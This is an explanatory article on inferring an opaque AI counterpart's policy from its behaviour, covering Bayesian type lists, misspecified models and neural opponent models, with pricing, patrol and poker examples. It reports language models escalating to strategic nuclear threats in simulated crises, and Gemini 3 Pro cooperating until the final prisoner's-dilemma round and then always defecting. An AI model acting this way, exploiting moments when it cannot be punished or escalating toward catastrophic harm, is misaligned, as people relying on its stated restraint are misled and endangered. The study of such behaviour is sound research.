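# Forming beliefs about an adversary's opaque AI policy from its observed behaviour

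## What it means to face an opaque policy

Opponent modelling is the practice of predicting how another decision-maker will act from a record of its past actions. The term comes from chess and similar games, but researchers now also apply it to negotiation, robot soccer, driving and military planning. A newer version of the problem arises when the other side has handed its decisions to a learned system, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. An outsider usually cannot inspect the program's code, its weights (the trained numbers that fix its behaviour) or its training, and so has to rely on the record of what the system did and in which situations. "Counterpart" is a neutral word for the agent, firm or state on the other side, which need not be an enemy.

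Such counterparts already exist outside games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes groups of AI agents that trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. It lists private information among the main causes of conflict between such agents.

### Three cases

In November 2026, students from Harvard, MIT and other Boston-area schools had an hour to build a program for a version of poker that none of them had seen before. The programs then played 10,000 simulated games against one another (Sreedhar, 2026, *Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard*). During the match, a program could learn about another only from the play. Trading programs on an exchange are in much the same position, because the other side of a trade is often a program too.

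A retailer that follows a rival's prices may likewise be following an algorithm. The US Federal Trade Commission, which sued Amazon in 2023 over its power in online retail, alleges that Amazon's pricing algorithm never moves first but copies rivals' price changes to the penny, up and down (quoted in GeekWire). The Commission also alleges that Amazon studied rivals' algorithms, testing from 2010 whether other online retailers tracked its prices so that it could raise prices on the products where they did (Insurance Journal, 2023). If the other sites followed, Amazon allegedly kept the higher price, and this "Project Nessie" allegedly brought in more than $1 billion in profit (Fortune, 2023). Amazon replies that the Commission "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, which it says it used to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low and dropped years ago. No court has settled the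 matter, and the two sides disagree over whether the trial should open in late March 2027 (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

The third case is a state whose rival has automated part of its retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system. The state can study the rival's exercises, alerts and conduct in earlier crises. It has never seen the system retaliate, so simulations are the nearest thing to data on how it would. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, a model chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

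### Policies, types and beliefs

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation and history. "Never move first, then copy the rival to the penny" is nearly a complete policy. A modeller can apply the idea to an invented market in which a firm and its rival each post a price every Monday, High or Low, without seeing the other's price first. The table gives weekly profit in thousands of dollars, with the firm's listed before the rival's.

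| | Rival posts High | Rival posts Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm posts High** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **Firm posts Low** | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the two met for only one week, the firm would earn more by posting Low whatever the rival did. It would earn 14 instead of 10 if the rival posted High, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival posted Low. Low is therefore the firm's best response, the action that earns the most against a given policy of the other side. The rival faces the same choice, so both post Low, and neither can gain by changing alone. A set of policies in which each is a best response to the others is an equilibrium.

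Over many weeks, the best price depends on what kind of rival the firm faces. Game theorists call each hypothesis about the rival a type, and a type specifies what the rival would do in every situation. Suppose the firm considers two types. A Copier posts whatever the firm posted the week before. A Discounter posts Low in four weeks out of five, at random, whatever the firm does. Against the Copier, always posting High earns 10 a week, while always posting Low earns 14 once and 5 a week after that. Against the Discounter, always posting Low averages 6.8 a week and always posting High only 3.6.

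The firm starts by giving each type a prior probability of one half. It posts High for a while, and the rival's first price is also High. A Copier would certainly have posted High, and a Discounter would have done so one week in five. The firm multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed price under that type, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the Copier a posterior probability of 5/6. After a second High it is 25/26, and the firm can settle on High with some confidence.

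The rival might also be an Avenger, which posts High until the firm posts Low once, and then posts Low for good. As long as the firm sticks to High, the Copier and the Avenger post the same prices, so even a thousand weeks of evidence would not change the odds between them. Their responses to a Low are off-path behaviour, meaning behaviour in situations that actual play never reaches, but they determine how much a one-week discount costs the firm. The discount brings in an extra 4 that week. If the rival is a Copier, the firm loses 8 the week after and then profits return to normal. If the rival is an Avenger, the firm loses at least 5 every week from then on.

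Payne's crisis games show the same problem. In games without a deadline GPT-5.2 was restrained. The median of its highest step on the escalation ladder was 175, on a scale where 125 marks nuclear signalling and 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline the median was 900, above the 850 that marks the threat of a strategic strike. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of the others, partly because rivals misread its earlier restraint. Claude, with a large territorial lead on turn 11 of 12, took that restraint as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was cracking, and lost. The evidence is only 21 games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two. This makes little difference to a modeller, because in either case the forecast relied on behaviour from a different kind of situation.

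### Watching, interacting and querying

How much a modeller can learn from a record of behaviour depends on how they obtained it. A modeller who only observes sees what the counterpart does in situations that other people or events bring about. The state facing automated retaliation is close to this position. It might deliberately provoke a minor response, but it cannot test the situation it cares about.

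A modeller who interacts with the counterpart chooses some of the moves it responds to. The firm in the pricing case can do this, and so can a poker program during a match. But every experiment is also a real move that can lead to losses. It may also change the counterpart's behaviour in unintended ways, a risk that Albrecht and Stone (2018) warn about in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. They note that researchers had paid little attention to this risk since first raising it in the late 1990s.

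Querying at will means testing a system's response to any situation, as often as one likes, at no cost and with the system keeping no memory of the queries. It requires a copy of the program or open access to it. A poker player preparing to face a published program can do this, as can a trader with a copy of the commercial software that the other side runs. Querying lets the modeller test situations outside the observed path of play, but it does not make the policy transparent, since no one can try every situation.

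A modeller can have different access to different systems. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), each participant built a pricing algorithm and could simulate how it would react to current market prices, but saw only the prices and results of the other player's algorithm.

### A learned system is not a person

People have always had to guess at each other's policies, and much of that skill also applies to AI adversaries. But a learned adversary differs from a human one in at least four ways that affect the guessing.

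The owner of an opaque policy can replace it overnight and keep the same name, whereas a rival manager's habits change over years. A record of past behaviour may then describe a system that no longer exists, and the prices carry no notice of the change. Participants in the pricing experiment faced a mild form of this problem in a later stage, when they met the same person again after that person had had a chance to rewrite the algorithm. Old records can still be useful after a replacement. Payne and Alloui-Cros had earlier collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a game with the same structure as the price table above. Models from each company showed a recognisable style, and Payne saw striking parallels to those styles in the newer models that played the crisis games.

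An AI policy can be very consistent until it is replaced. The same weights run on the ten-thousandth hand as on the first, unaffected by fatigue or grudges. Many systems choose partly at random, so their actions may vary even when the probabilities behind them stay the same. Software also copies easily, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so one copy's behaviour is evidence about every other copy running on the same settings. This consistency is the only respect in which a machine is easier to model than a person, but it helps a great deal.

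An opaque policy may fail oddly in unfamiliar situations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the best-known example, in which researchers trained a program specifically to play against KataGo, then among the strongest Go programs. The attack relies on groups of stones that join up in a ring, and it worked even when KataGo spent up to ten million steps of search on each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned the attack and used it by hand to beat several superhuman programs. Nobody who had watched KataGo beat strong players would have predicted this weakness from those games. Strong play in ordinary positions is decent evidence that a human will play competently in strange ones, but it is weaker evidence for a learned system.

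The owner of a learned system may not know what it will do. Juliana Li, a competitor at the Harvard tournament, told Sreedhar that an entrant could do well without knowing how to play poker, or even what the variant was. A spy among the owners may therefore learn only their guess about the system's behaviour, rather than a plan like the one a spy on a general's staff could report. For the same reason, an owner can sincerely promise restraint and be wrong about what the system will do.

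### What the modeller wants to know

A modeller may want to know the counterpart's next action, its goal, its response to a move that nobody has tried on it, or whether its owner can override it. These questions require different evidence, and a good answer to one can be useless for answering another.

An opponent's next action is the easiest to study, because each new move can be used to check the last forecast. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, found that the vast majority of methods try to predict only the opponent's next state. That may be nearly enough for a poker program.

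A modeller who knew the adversary's goal could forecast its behaviour in new situations by working out what would serve that goal. Albrecht and Stone remark that observed actions are hard to generalise when the agent's preferences are unknown. The usual remedy is to assume that the agent pursues its goal rationally and ask which goal would explain its observed actions. That assumption is less reliable for a system that fails in strange positions, because the modeller needs it to hold in unfamiliar situations.

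The pricing firm wants to know how its adversary would respond to an untried move before it discounts, and the state wants to know the same before it calls a bluff. Nashed and Zilberstein note that the rules of robot soccer allow all the players to crowd into one quarter of the pitch, but this never happens in real matches, so a model of the game can leave such situations out and be simpler without being less accurate. A state that wants to know how an automated system would answer an attack can't leave them out, because its question is about situations that don't occur in the behaviour it observes.

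In games the program's move stands, so the question of whether its owner can override it rarely arises. In the pricing experiment, too, designers could not change a submitted algorithm until the next stage. Outside the laboratory somebody can often switch the system off, and the modeller then faces the machine in routine circumstances and people in exceptional ones. A record of routine behaviour is evidence about the machine alone. Where the concern is retaliation, the existence of an override may matter more than anything in the system's record, since it determines who would decide to carry it out.

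### How the field developed

Nashed and Zilberstein date opponent modelling to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced game theory. The early answer for games of pure conflict was minimax, in which a player assumes the worst and chooses the move that does best against it, without modelling the opponent. In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as the other's policy and responds to it. John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update on each other's moves will come to predict play correctly if their initial beliefs give some probability to everything that can actually happen.

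Artificial intelligence researchers approached the problem practically, through games. Chess programs relied on minimax, which assumes a perfect opponent, but real opponents have limits. By the early 1990s, several researchers were showing how a program that modelled those limits could do better than one that assumed perfect play. Poker added hidden cards, and robot soccer added noise and continuous movement. In robot soccer, even labelling an action became hard, because a ball that travels towards the goal and passes near a teammate may be a shot or a pass.

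Albrecht and Stone surveyed these approaches in 2018. They define a model as a function that takes part of the history and returns a prediction about the other agent's actions, class (say, "aggressive"), goals or beliefs. They sort the methods into seven families. Policy reconstruction fits a model to observed actions from scratch, and it can need many observations. Type-based reasoning picks among known types, as in the pricing example, and adapts quickly if the true type or something close to it is on the list. Classification assigns a label using machine learning. Plan recognition infers a goal and the steps towards it, mostly assuming that the other agent does not know it is being observed. Recursive reasoning simulates the other agent's reasoning, including its reasoning about the modeller. Graphical models represent what a decision depends on, and group modelling treats several agents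 as a unit.

The 2022 survey covered only adversaries and was more critical. Nashed and Zilberstein compared dozens of systems and found no algorithm with lasting success in any domain; techniques changed with trends in machine learning. Many studies assumed that the opponent's strategy is fixed, which stops being true as soon as the owner retrains the system. Few measured whether better predictions led to better play, which is the purpose of modelling an opponent. They also noted that opponent modellers had not borrowed the methods software engineers have used since the 1970s to reconstruct how programs work from traces of their execution, without the source code.

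Deep learning has since changed the tools more than the difficulties. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular approach in which a neural network compresses an opponent's policy into a short list of numbers, which the agent's own policy takes as input. In much of this work, the agent faces a new, randomly drawn opponent in each episode of play. A narrower version of the problem has the agent face a single set of opponents that evolves from one episode to the next, which is more realistic for a firm that meets the same rival year after year. The review *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) adds that a large portion of existing methods still rely on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) designed for a single agent in an environment where nobody else is learning.

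## Listing possible policies and updating on each move

The pricing firm that weighed a Copier against a Discounter was using a small version of a general method. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call it the type-based method and study it for agents, such as automated traders and care robots, that have to deal with strangers. They treat a type as a black-box program that need not match the counterpart's internal workings, so the method suits opaque policies. A type can learn during play or react to something that happened a hundred moves ago, as long as the modeller can write that behaviour down.

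### The procedure

1. Write down a list of types.
2. Give each type a prior probability, and give none of them zero.
3. After each move, look up the probability that each type assigned to that move in that situation. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole record gives the type's likelihood.
4. Multiply each type's likelihood by its prior and divide by the total over all types. The results are the posteriors.
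5. For each action of one's own, work out what would follow under each type, weight the outcomes by the posteriors, and take the action with the best expected payoff. Then go back to step 3.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\Pr(\theta \mid H^t) = \frac{L(H^t \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} L(H^t \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}, \qquad L(H^t \mid \theta) = \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(H^\tau, a^\tau, \theta).$$

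Here θ is a type and P(θ) is its prior probability. H^t is the history up to time t, a^τ is the counterpart's action at time τ, and π(H^τ, a^τ, θ) is the probability that a counterpart of type θ takes that action after history H^τ.

Step 5 takes the most computation. Every type is a complete policy, so the modeller can simulate each one in situations that have never come up, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead. If the true type is on the list, the modeller needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because planning far enough ahead already takes into account what each action would reveal about the counterpart.

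### An automated patrol

Suppose an automated patrol system guards a disputed stretch of sea. When a foreign boat crosses the line, the system either sends a drone or does nothing. The analysts on the other side list three possible policies. The system sends a drone with probability 0.9 under Strict, 0.5 under Selective and 0.1 under Lax. The analysts assign these policies prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The system then sends a drone after the first two incursions but not after the third.

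| | Strict | Selective | Lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After one answer | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| After two answers | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| After two answers and no answer | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

For the bottom row, the likelihood of Strict is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and multiplying by its prior gives 0.0162. The same calculation gives 0.0625 for Selective and 0.0027 for Lax. Dividing each product by their total, 0.0814, gives the posteriors. Strict was the most probable policy after two answers, but the third result had only a one in ten chance under Strict, so its probability fell back to about its prior.

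The forecast probability that the system answers the next incursion is the average of the three answer rates, weighted by the posteriors: 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.57. For longer plans, the analysts have to keep the types separate. The chance that the system answers the next two incursions is about 0.35, not 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32, because an answer to the first would make Strict more likely again.

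Some current systems keep this arithmetic explicit. HARP, described in *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026), holds a posterior over a fixed library of personas and updates it by formula. An experiment in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) provides a good reason not to leave this job to a language model. Models were told in the prompt that their opponent was one of two types. When the types differed in their payoffs, a model had to work out how each type would play and then compare that with the opponent's past moves. Models could do either step alone but failed to combine them.

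*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found something similar in GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026. The model predicted and chose better when the researchers gave it correct beliefs about the opponent. Its forecasts from the history of play did not consistently improve when it reported its beliefs in more depth or kept its own notes.

### Counterparts that switch type

The formula multiplies probabilities on the assumption that the counterpart has a single type throughout. Suppose instead that the patrol's owner has two programs, one that always answers and one that never does, and tosses a coin before each incursion to choose between them. The first answer rules out the program that never answers, and the first silence rules out the other. Both likelihoods are then zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

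Albrecht and colleagues' alternative, the sum posterior, adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

$$L(H^t \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(H^\tau, a^\tau, \theta).$$

With the sum form, no single move can eliminate a type, and in the coin-toss case the posterior correctly settles at one half for each program. But the sum form updates slowly. After two answers and a silence, it gives Strict 0.26, Selective 0.51 and Lax 0.23, hardly different from the priors. It can also go wrong where the product form works. If the counterpart always answers, and the list contains "always answers" and "answers half the time", every incursion adds 1 to the first total and 0.5 to the second, so the posterior stays at two-thirds and one-third however many incursions there are.

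Albrecht and colleagues proved that the sum form finds the true mixture if, in the long run, the types never choose the same action and none of them acts at random. Strict, Selective and Lax meet neither condition. Learning systems often explore at random early in training and then settle down, so they can still meet the condition on randomness. The proof also needs equal priors, because in this form a prior multiplies a running total and its influence never fades.

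With several counterparts there is a further complication. Imagine a northern and a southern patrol system that share one drone, so that exactly one of them answers each time. The sum form treats the systems separately and ends up giving a quarter to each of the four combinations, including the one in which both answer. The correlated posterior scores whole combinations of types:

$$\Pr(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n \mid H^t) = \eta\,P(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\prod_{j=1}^{n}\pi_j(H^\tau, a_j^\tau, \theta_j),$$

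where η rescales the results to add up to one. This form does learn that the systems take turns, under the same conditions as the sum form. It is costly, though: ten systems with three types each make 59,049 combinations to track instead of 30 separate numbers. For a single learned system that its owner leaves alone between updates, the product form is the sensible default, with a fresh start whenever the modeller suspects an update.

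### The grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the main guarantee for the product form. In an infinitely repeated game, updating leads to accurate predictions if the initial beliefs give some probability to everything that can happen. The simplest way to meet this condition is to list the true policy with a prior above zero, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Players who meet the condition and choose their best responses end up playing an equilibrium.

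Any positive prior on the true type is enough for the modeller's forecasts to become accurate. If the true type has a prior of 0.2, the mixture of all the types always gives the record of moves at least a fifth of the probability that the true type gives it. If the mixture kept forecasting noticeably worse than the true type, its probability for the record would eventually fall below that bound, so the noticeable errors must eventually stop. Albrecht and colleagues extended the result from a single repeated game to settings whose state changes during play. From some point onwards, the modeller's probability for any future course of play stays within any chosen percentage of the true probability.

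Accurate predictions do not always identify the type, as with the Copier and the Avenger, and sometimes even an experiment cannot identify it. Suppose that a provocation sends the patrol into permanent alert with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under another, and that the two types otherwise behave identically. Once the alert has begun, both types behave the same way forever, so the analysts will never know for certain which one they face. The guarantee also sets no number of moves by which predictions must become accurate, and Albrecht and colleagues leave open whether anyone can bound the error after a given number of moves.

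A prior that rules nothing out can prevent the analysts from learning. Suppose they give equal weight to every rule that fixes, for each possible history, whether the system answers an incursion. Each new incursion follows a history that has never occurred before, and half of the rules that fit the record so far have the system answer at that point. The forecast therefore stays at 0.5, even after a thousand answers in a row. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) makes the general point that the grain-of-truth condition is demanding and that a prior spread smoothly over all strategies can fail it.

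A smooth prior over a narrower family can work well. If the analysts assume that the system answers at some fixed rate, and treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, their forecast after k answers in n incursions is (k + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.6 after two answers in three. The forecast converges on the true rate even though no single rate had a positive prior, so a grain of truth is sufficient but not necessary. The modeller needs a family small enough to learn and broad enough to contain the truth or something very close to it.

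Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends the result to language-model agents. Such agents seem to draw one hypothesis from their beliefs and act as if it were true, rather than work out the best response to the whole mixture. Kang proves that play between them still ends up close to an equilibrium. The proof assumes a grain of truth and excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, in which no pair of fixed choices is stable. A patrol and a smuggler are often in such a game, since each gains by surprising the other, and impossibility results exist for players predicting each other in these games.

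### When the true rule is missing from the list

Now suppose that the patrol answers every incursion at night and none by day, but no policy on the list depends on the time of day. After ten incursions at night and ten by day, ten have been answered and ten have not. Selective gives that record a probability of 0.5²⁰, while Strict gives it 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰. The record is therefore about 27,000 times as likely under Selective as under Strict, and the ratio is the same for Lax. The posterior on Selective is above 0.9999, and the forecast probability of an answer is 0.5 for any incursion, although the true probability is 1 at night and 0 by day.

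More data would not help, because when the truth is not on the list, the posterior concentrates on whichever listed type is closest to it. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) draws on this result, which Berk published in 1966. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds that of the type's probability. For a record that is half answers and half silences, the divergence is zero for Selective and 0.51 per incursion for Strict and Lax. Over 20 incursions that adds up to 10.2, so the record is e^10.2, or about 27,000, times as probable under Selective as under Strict or Lax.

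*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) adds that the closest type depends on the modeller's own actions, because they determine which situations arise. Suppose the state starts sending its boats only by day. After 19 more incursions without an answer, Lax overtakes Selective, and the forecast heads towards 0.1. But if the state then sends a boat across at night, it will certainly meet a drone.

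Learned systems do have hidden conditions of this kind. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played games including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer punish it. From the first nine rounds alone, it would have seemed fairly cooperative.

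A policy can also depend on much stranger conditions than whether it is the last round. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that, with the rules and payoffs held constant, the language of the prompt changed how models played more than the choice of model did. Arabic prompts produced the most unconditional defection, while English and Chinese prompts produced more of a strategy of repeating a move that has just done well and otherwise switching. The models included GPT-4o and others of that generation, so the pattern may not hold today. But an analyst who had not recorded the language could not have found it. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can become very unreliable when the modeller does not know which factors the other agent responds to and cannot reconstruct them from the record.

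If the record does include the time of day, adding a type solves the problem. A Night-only type with a prior of one in ten thousand would lead Selective by about 200 to 1 after the 20 incursions. The hard part is thinking of the right type, and software can now do some of that work. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a method in which a language model reads a short stretch of behaviour and writes many small Python programs that could have produced it. Bayesian updating then weighs the programs. Each program assigns probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and splits the small remainder ε among the other actions, so one slip by the agent does not eliminate an otherwise correct program.

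Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents that followed ten hand-written scripts in a grid world, on people acting out the same scripts, and on agents run by language models in a household simulator. It beat all the rival methods and predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did. It could also reuse a program in a new layout without relearning it. Human forecasters still did much better on some scripts, including "patrol the grid clockwise". The results show that a program can fill out a list of types, but they are weak evidence about adversaries because the scripts were simple and none of the agents was trying to hide its rule.

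### Testing whether any listed type fits

A posterior only compares the listed types with each other. A value of 0.9999 for Selective means that the other types fit the record far worse, but Selective could still be a poor description. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a test of whether each type, taken alone, could plausibly have produced the record.

At every move, the test samples actions from the type's probabilities in the same situation, which builds up a set of simulated records to compare with the real one. It scores each record against those probabilities. One score is high when the counterpart takes actions whose probability under the type is near the highest, and another compares how often the counterpart took each action with how often the type would have. The test then uses the simulated scores to estimate how unusual the real record's score would be if the type were correct.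 The modeller rejects the type if the p-value is below 0.01. The same test works on the whole mixture, because a set of types weighted by their posteriors behaves like a single type with averaged probabilities.

In simulations of 10,000 moves with randomly generated behaviours, the test was nearly always right, even with 20 possible actions, and 50 simulated records were enough for this accuracy. It did badly only when it relied on overall action frequencies, which are similar in the long run for any two such behaviours.

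Against counterparts that adapt to the other player, the test was generally good at accepting correct types but had mixed results in rejecting wrong ones, because a wrong type may differ from the true one only in how it would act in situations that never arise in play. Accuracy improved a lot when the other player moved at random, but it stayed fairly low for neural networks, some of which differed only very slightly in their probabilities.

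The test can also miss that the patrol's answers depend on the time of day. If night and day incursions come in random order, the answers look like coin tosses, which is what Selective specifies. None of the scores that Albrecht and colleagues tried takes the time of day into account, so the test would go on accepting Selective. But the user chooses the scores, so an analyst who suspects that the time matters can add one for it. Over 20 incursions, coin tosses would match night and day perfectly only about once in a million tries. Short records need more care, because after six incursions the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 64, and someone who checks 60 possible conditions should expect to find about one by luck.

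A modeller who rejects every type can write new ones or fall back on a cautious default, such as the policy that does best in the worst case. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes players who hold a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, test it frequently against the opponent's recent actions, and adopt a new one when it fails. Testing on recent actions also helps when the opponent is a learned system, because its owner may retrain it at any time.

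### Where the prior comes from

The choice of prior can affect long-run payoffs even when a few observations are enough to outweigh it. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten methods of setting the prior on all 78 distinct two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes. The modeller was given ten possible types, always including the true one. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and mostly within 20. The prior still affected payoffs, in some cases after thousands of rounds, because different priors led to different opening moves, which shaped how the other player behaved from then on. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect and sometimes increased it.

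The modeller earned the highest payoff with an optimistic prior, which gave the most weight to the types against which it stood to earn the most. This prior did consistently better than equal weights. Putting extra weight on a random half of the types made no consistent difference, so the gain came from the optimism rather than from concentrating the prior. An optimistic prior is reasonable at the start of a game in which a wrong guess loses a few rounds, but it would be a poor choice for an armed patrol, where the first mistake may do serious harm. There the prior should reflect what the analysts know about the system.

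If observers know how the owner trained the policy, they can train stand-ins and use those as types. Albrecht and colleagues produced some of their types in a similar way, by breeding decision trees and small neural networks that competed with each other. The breeding process rewarded trees for being different from the rest as well as for winning, because otherwise they tended to become nearly identical, and near-copies add little to a list meant to cover different possibilities.

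Other systems from the same developer are a second source, and there are now good data on them for language models. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers, recording 826,990 decisions across 38 games. The models played much alike in coordination and competitive games, so a modeller can set a fairly narrow prior in those games for a model nobody has tested. But cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than a model's size or generation did. Anthropic's four frontier models all fell between 69% and 71.5%.

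The same data show how a prior based on sister systems can mislead. Anthropic's two cheaper models cooperated only about 40% of the time. Google's models rose from 8.3% cooperation to 56.8% over successive generations, while OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. An analyst who assumed that GPT-5 Mini would play like its predecessor would have been badly wrong. But if the analyst had reserved 5% of the prior for a type that cooperates only 6% of the time, five defections in a row would have made that type the more probable one.

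Sister systems can supply the probabilities of each type's moves as well as its prior. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports earlier tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros, gives each developer's model a "fingerprint", the probability that it cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. After mutual cooperation, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cooperated again about 99% of the time, so those rounds give almost no help in distinguishing them. After cooperating while the other player defected, Anthropic's model cooperated again with probability 0.63, OpenAI's with 0.47 and Google's with 0.09. Seeing an opponent cooperate once in that situation therefore favours Anthropic's model over Google's by about 7 to 1.

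Finally, if the owner's doctrine includes a published rule that every incursion will be answered, that is a reason to raise the prior on Strict, but only to the extent that the owner's earlier systems have followed its announced rules. Doctrine describes what the owner wants, and a learned system may do something else. It is more useful for deciding which types to list. If the rules of engagement treat night differently from day, or unmanned boats differently from crewed ones, the analysts have a reason to record those details from the first incursion and to include types that depend on them.

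## Training a model on the counterpart's record

The patrol analysts could fix their list once somebody thought of a type that responds only at night, but often nobody can think of the right type. A patrol that responds to a boat's speed, heading, size and radio traffic, as well as to its own recent sorties, could follow far more rules than anyone can write down. *RevengeBench* (2026) tests one option, which is to recover the policy as program code. The more common option is to train a neural network on records of many policies, so that it learns which differences between them help with prediction.

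### The standard design

Suppose the analysts hold logs from forty patrol systems, some real and some simulated. The usual design has five steps.

1. Collect trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one episode, here one incursion from first contact to withdrawal. Each system in the pool contributes several.
2. Compress the trajectory into a vector. An encoder, a neural network that reads a sequence, turns the episode so far into a short list of numbers, often between 8 and 32 of them.
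3. Train the vector to predict. Another network, the decoder, takes the vector and the current situation and gives a probability for each action the counterpart might take next. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the action it did take.
4. Train one's own policy with the vector as an extra input. The policy plays against the pool and learns by trial and reward to act differently when the vector differs.
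5. Face a new counterpart. The weights stay fixed, and only the vector changes as moves come in.

In symbols, step 3 minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log f(a_t \mid s_t, z_t), \qquad z_t = g(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Here s_t and a_t are the situation and the counterpart's action at time t, g is the encoder, z_t is the vector and f is the decoder. The logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the record, the same quantity used to rank the types on a list. The vector therefore plays the role of the posterior, and the weights play the role of the prior because they hold what the systems in the pool have in common.

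*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) compares neural networks' forecasts of an agent's moves with the correct Bayesian forecasts. Each agent chooses among five moves with fixed probabilities. In one population almost every agent had a favourite move, and in another the probabilities were more even. If an agent has moved left once, the correct probability that it will move left again is 0.96 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. Networks trained on 1,000 agents from one population came close to the correct forecasts for that population without being given a prior.

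The team then trained a network on 120 neural-network agents moving through small mazes and tested it on 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The network inferred which kind an agent was from a few of its past episodes. It also separated the sighted agents without memory by whether they followed the left-hand or right-hand wall, a difference the researchers had not known about. But each agent acted alone, and the network saw the whole maze and every move. *ToMCAT* (2025) has since applied the same design to agents that work in teams.

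In *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, entirely on stored games. It reads a window of the opponent's most recent games and chooses a reply without changing its weights. (A language model with the record in its prompt adapts in the same way, with uneven skill.) The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the transformer acts as if it drew one opponent policy from the posterior and replied to that. It converges on the right policy if that policy was in the training pool, which is the grain-of-truth condition again.

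In tests, the opponent changed policy every 50 episodes without notice. In one set-up of a three-player game with continuous movement, the system averaged 105.6 points against policies from its training pool and 109.5 against new ones. A method that used only its own side of the play averaged 66.9 against the pool and −10.1 against new policies. OMIS, a later system from the same group, uses predictions of the opponent's moves to search ahead in simulated play before each decision.

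### What the vector should predict

A model trained on the counterpart's record can predict its next action, but other targets are sometimes more useful. In rock-paper-scissors a player only needs to predict the opponent's next move, while in chess a player also needs to know where the position is heading. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared four targets in four games: the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, the state of the game a step or two ahead, and the modeller's own reward over the next few steps.

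Each target did poorly in at least one game. Predicting one's own reward worked best in a predator-prey chase and a food-gathering game, but worked poorly in a three-card version of poker, where the future state and the opponent's observations, which include its hidden card, were better targets. The opponent's next action was generally a weak target, except in simulated football, where it was highly competitive with the other targets.

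A simple classifier that read only the reward-trained vector could identify the agent's opponent far more often than chance, even though the reward target may seem to have little to do with the opponent. The vector had to encode differences between opponents because those differences changed the agent's score. The researchers also built a system that trains all four vectors and learns how much weight to give each. It matched or beat the best single target in three games and did slightly worse in poker.

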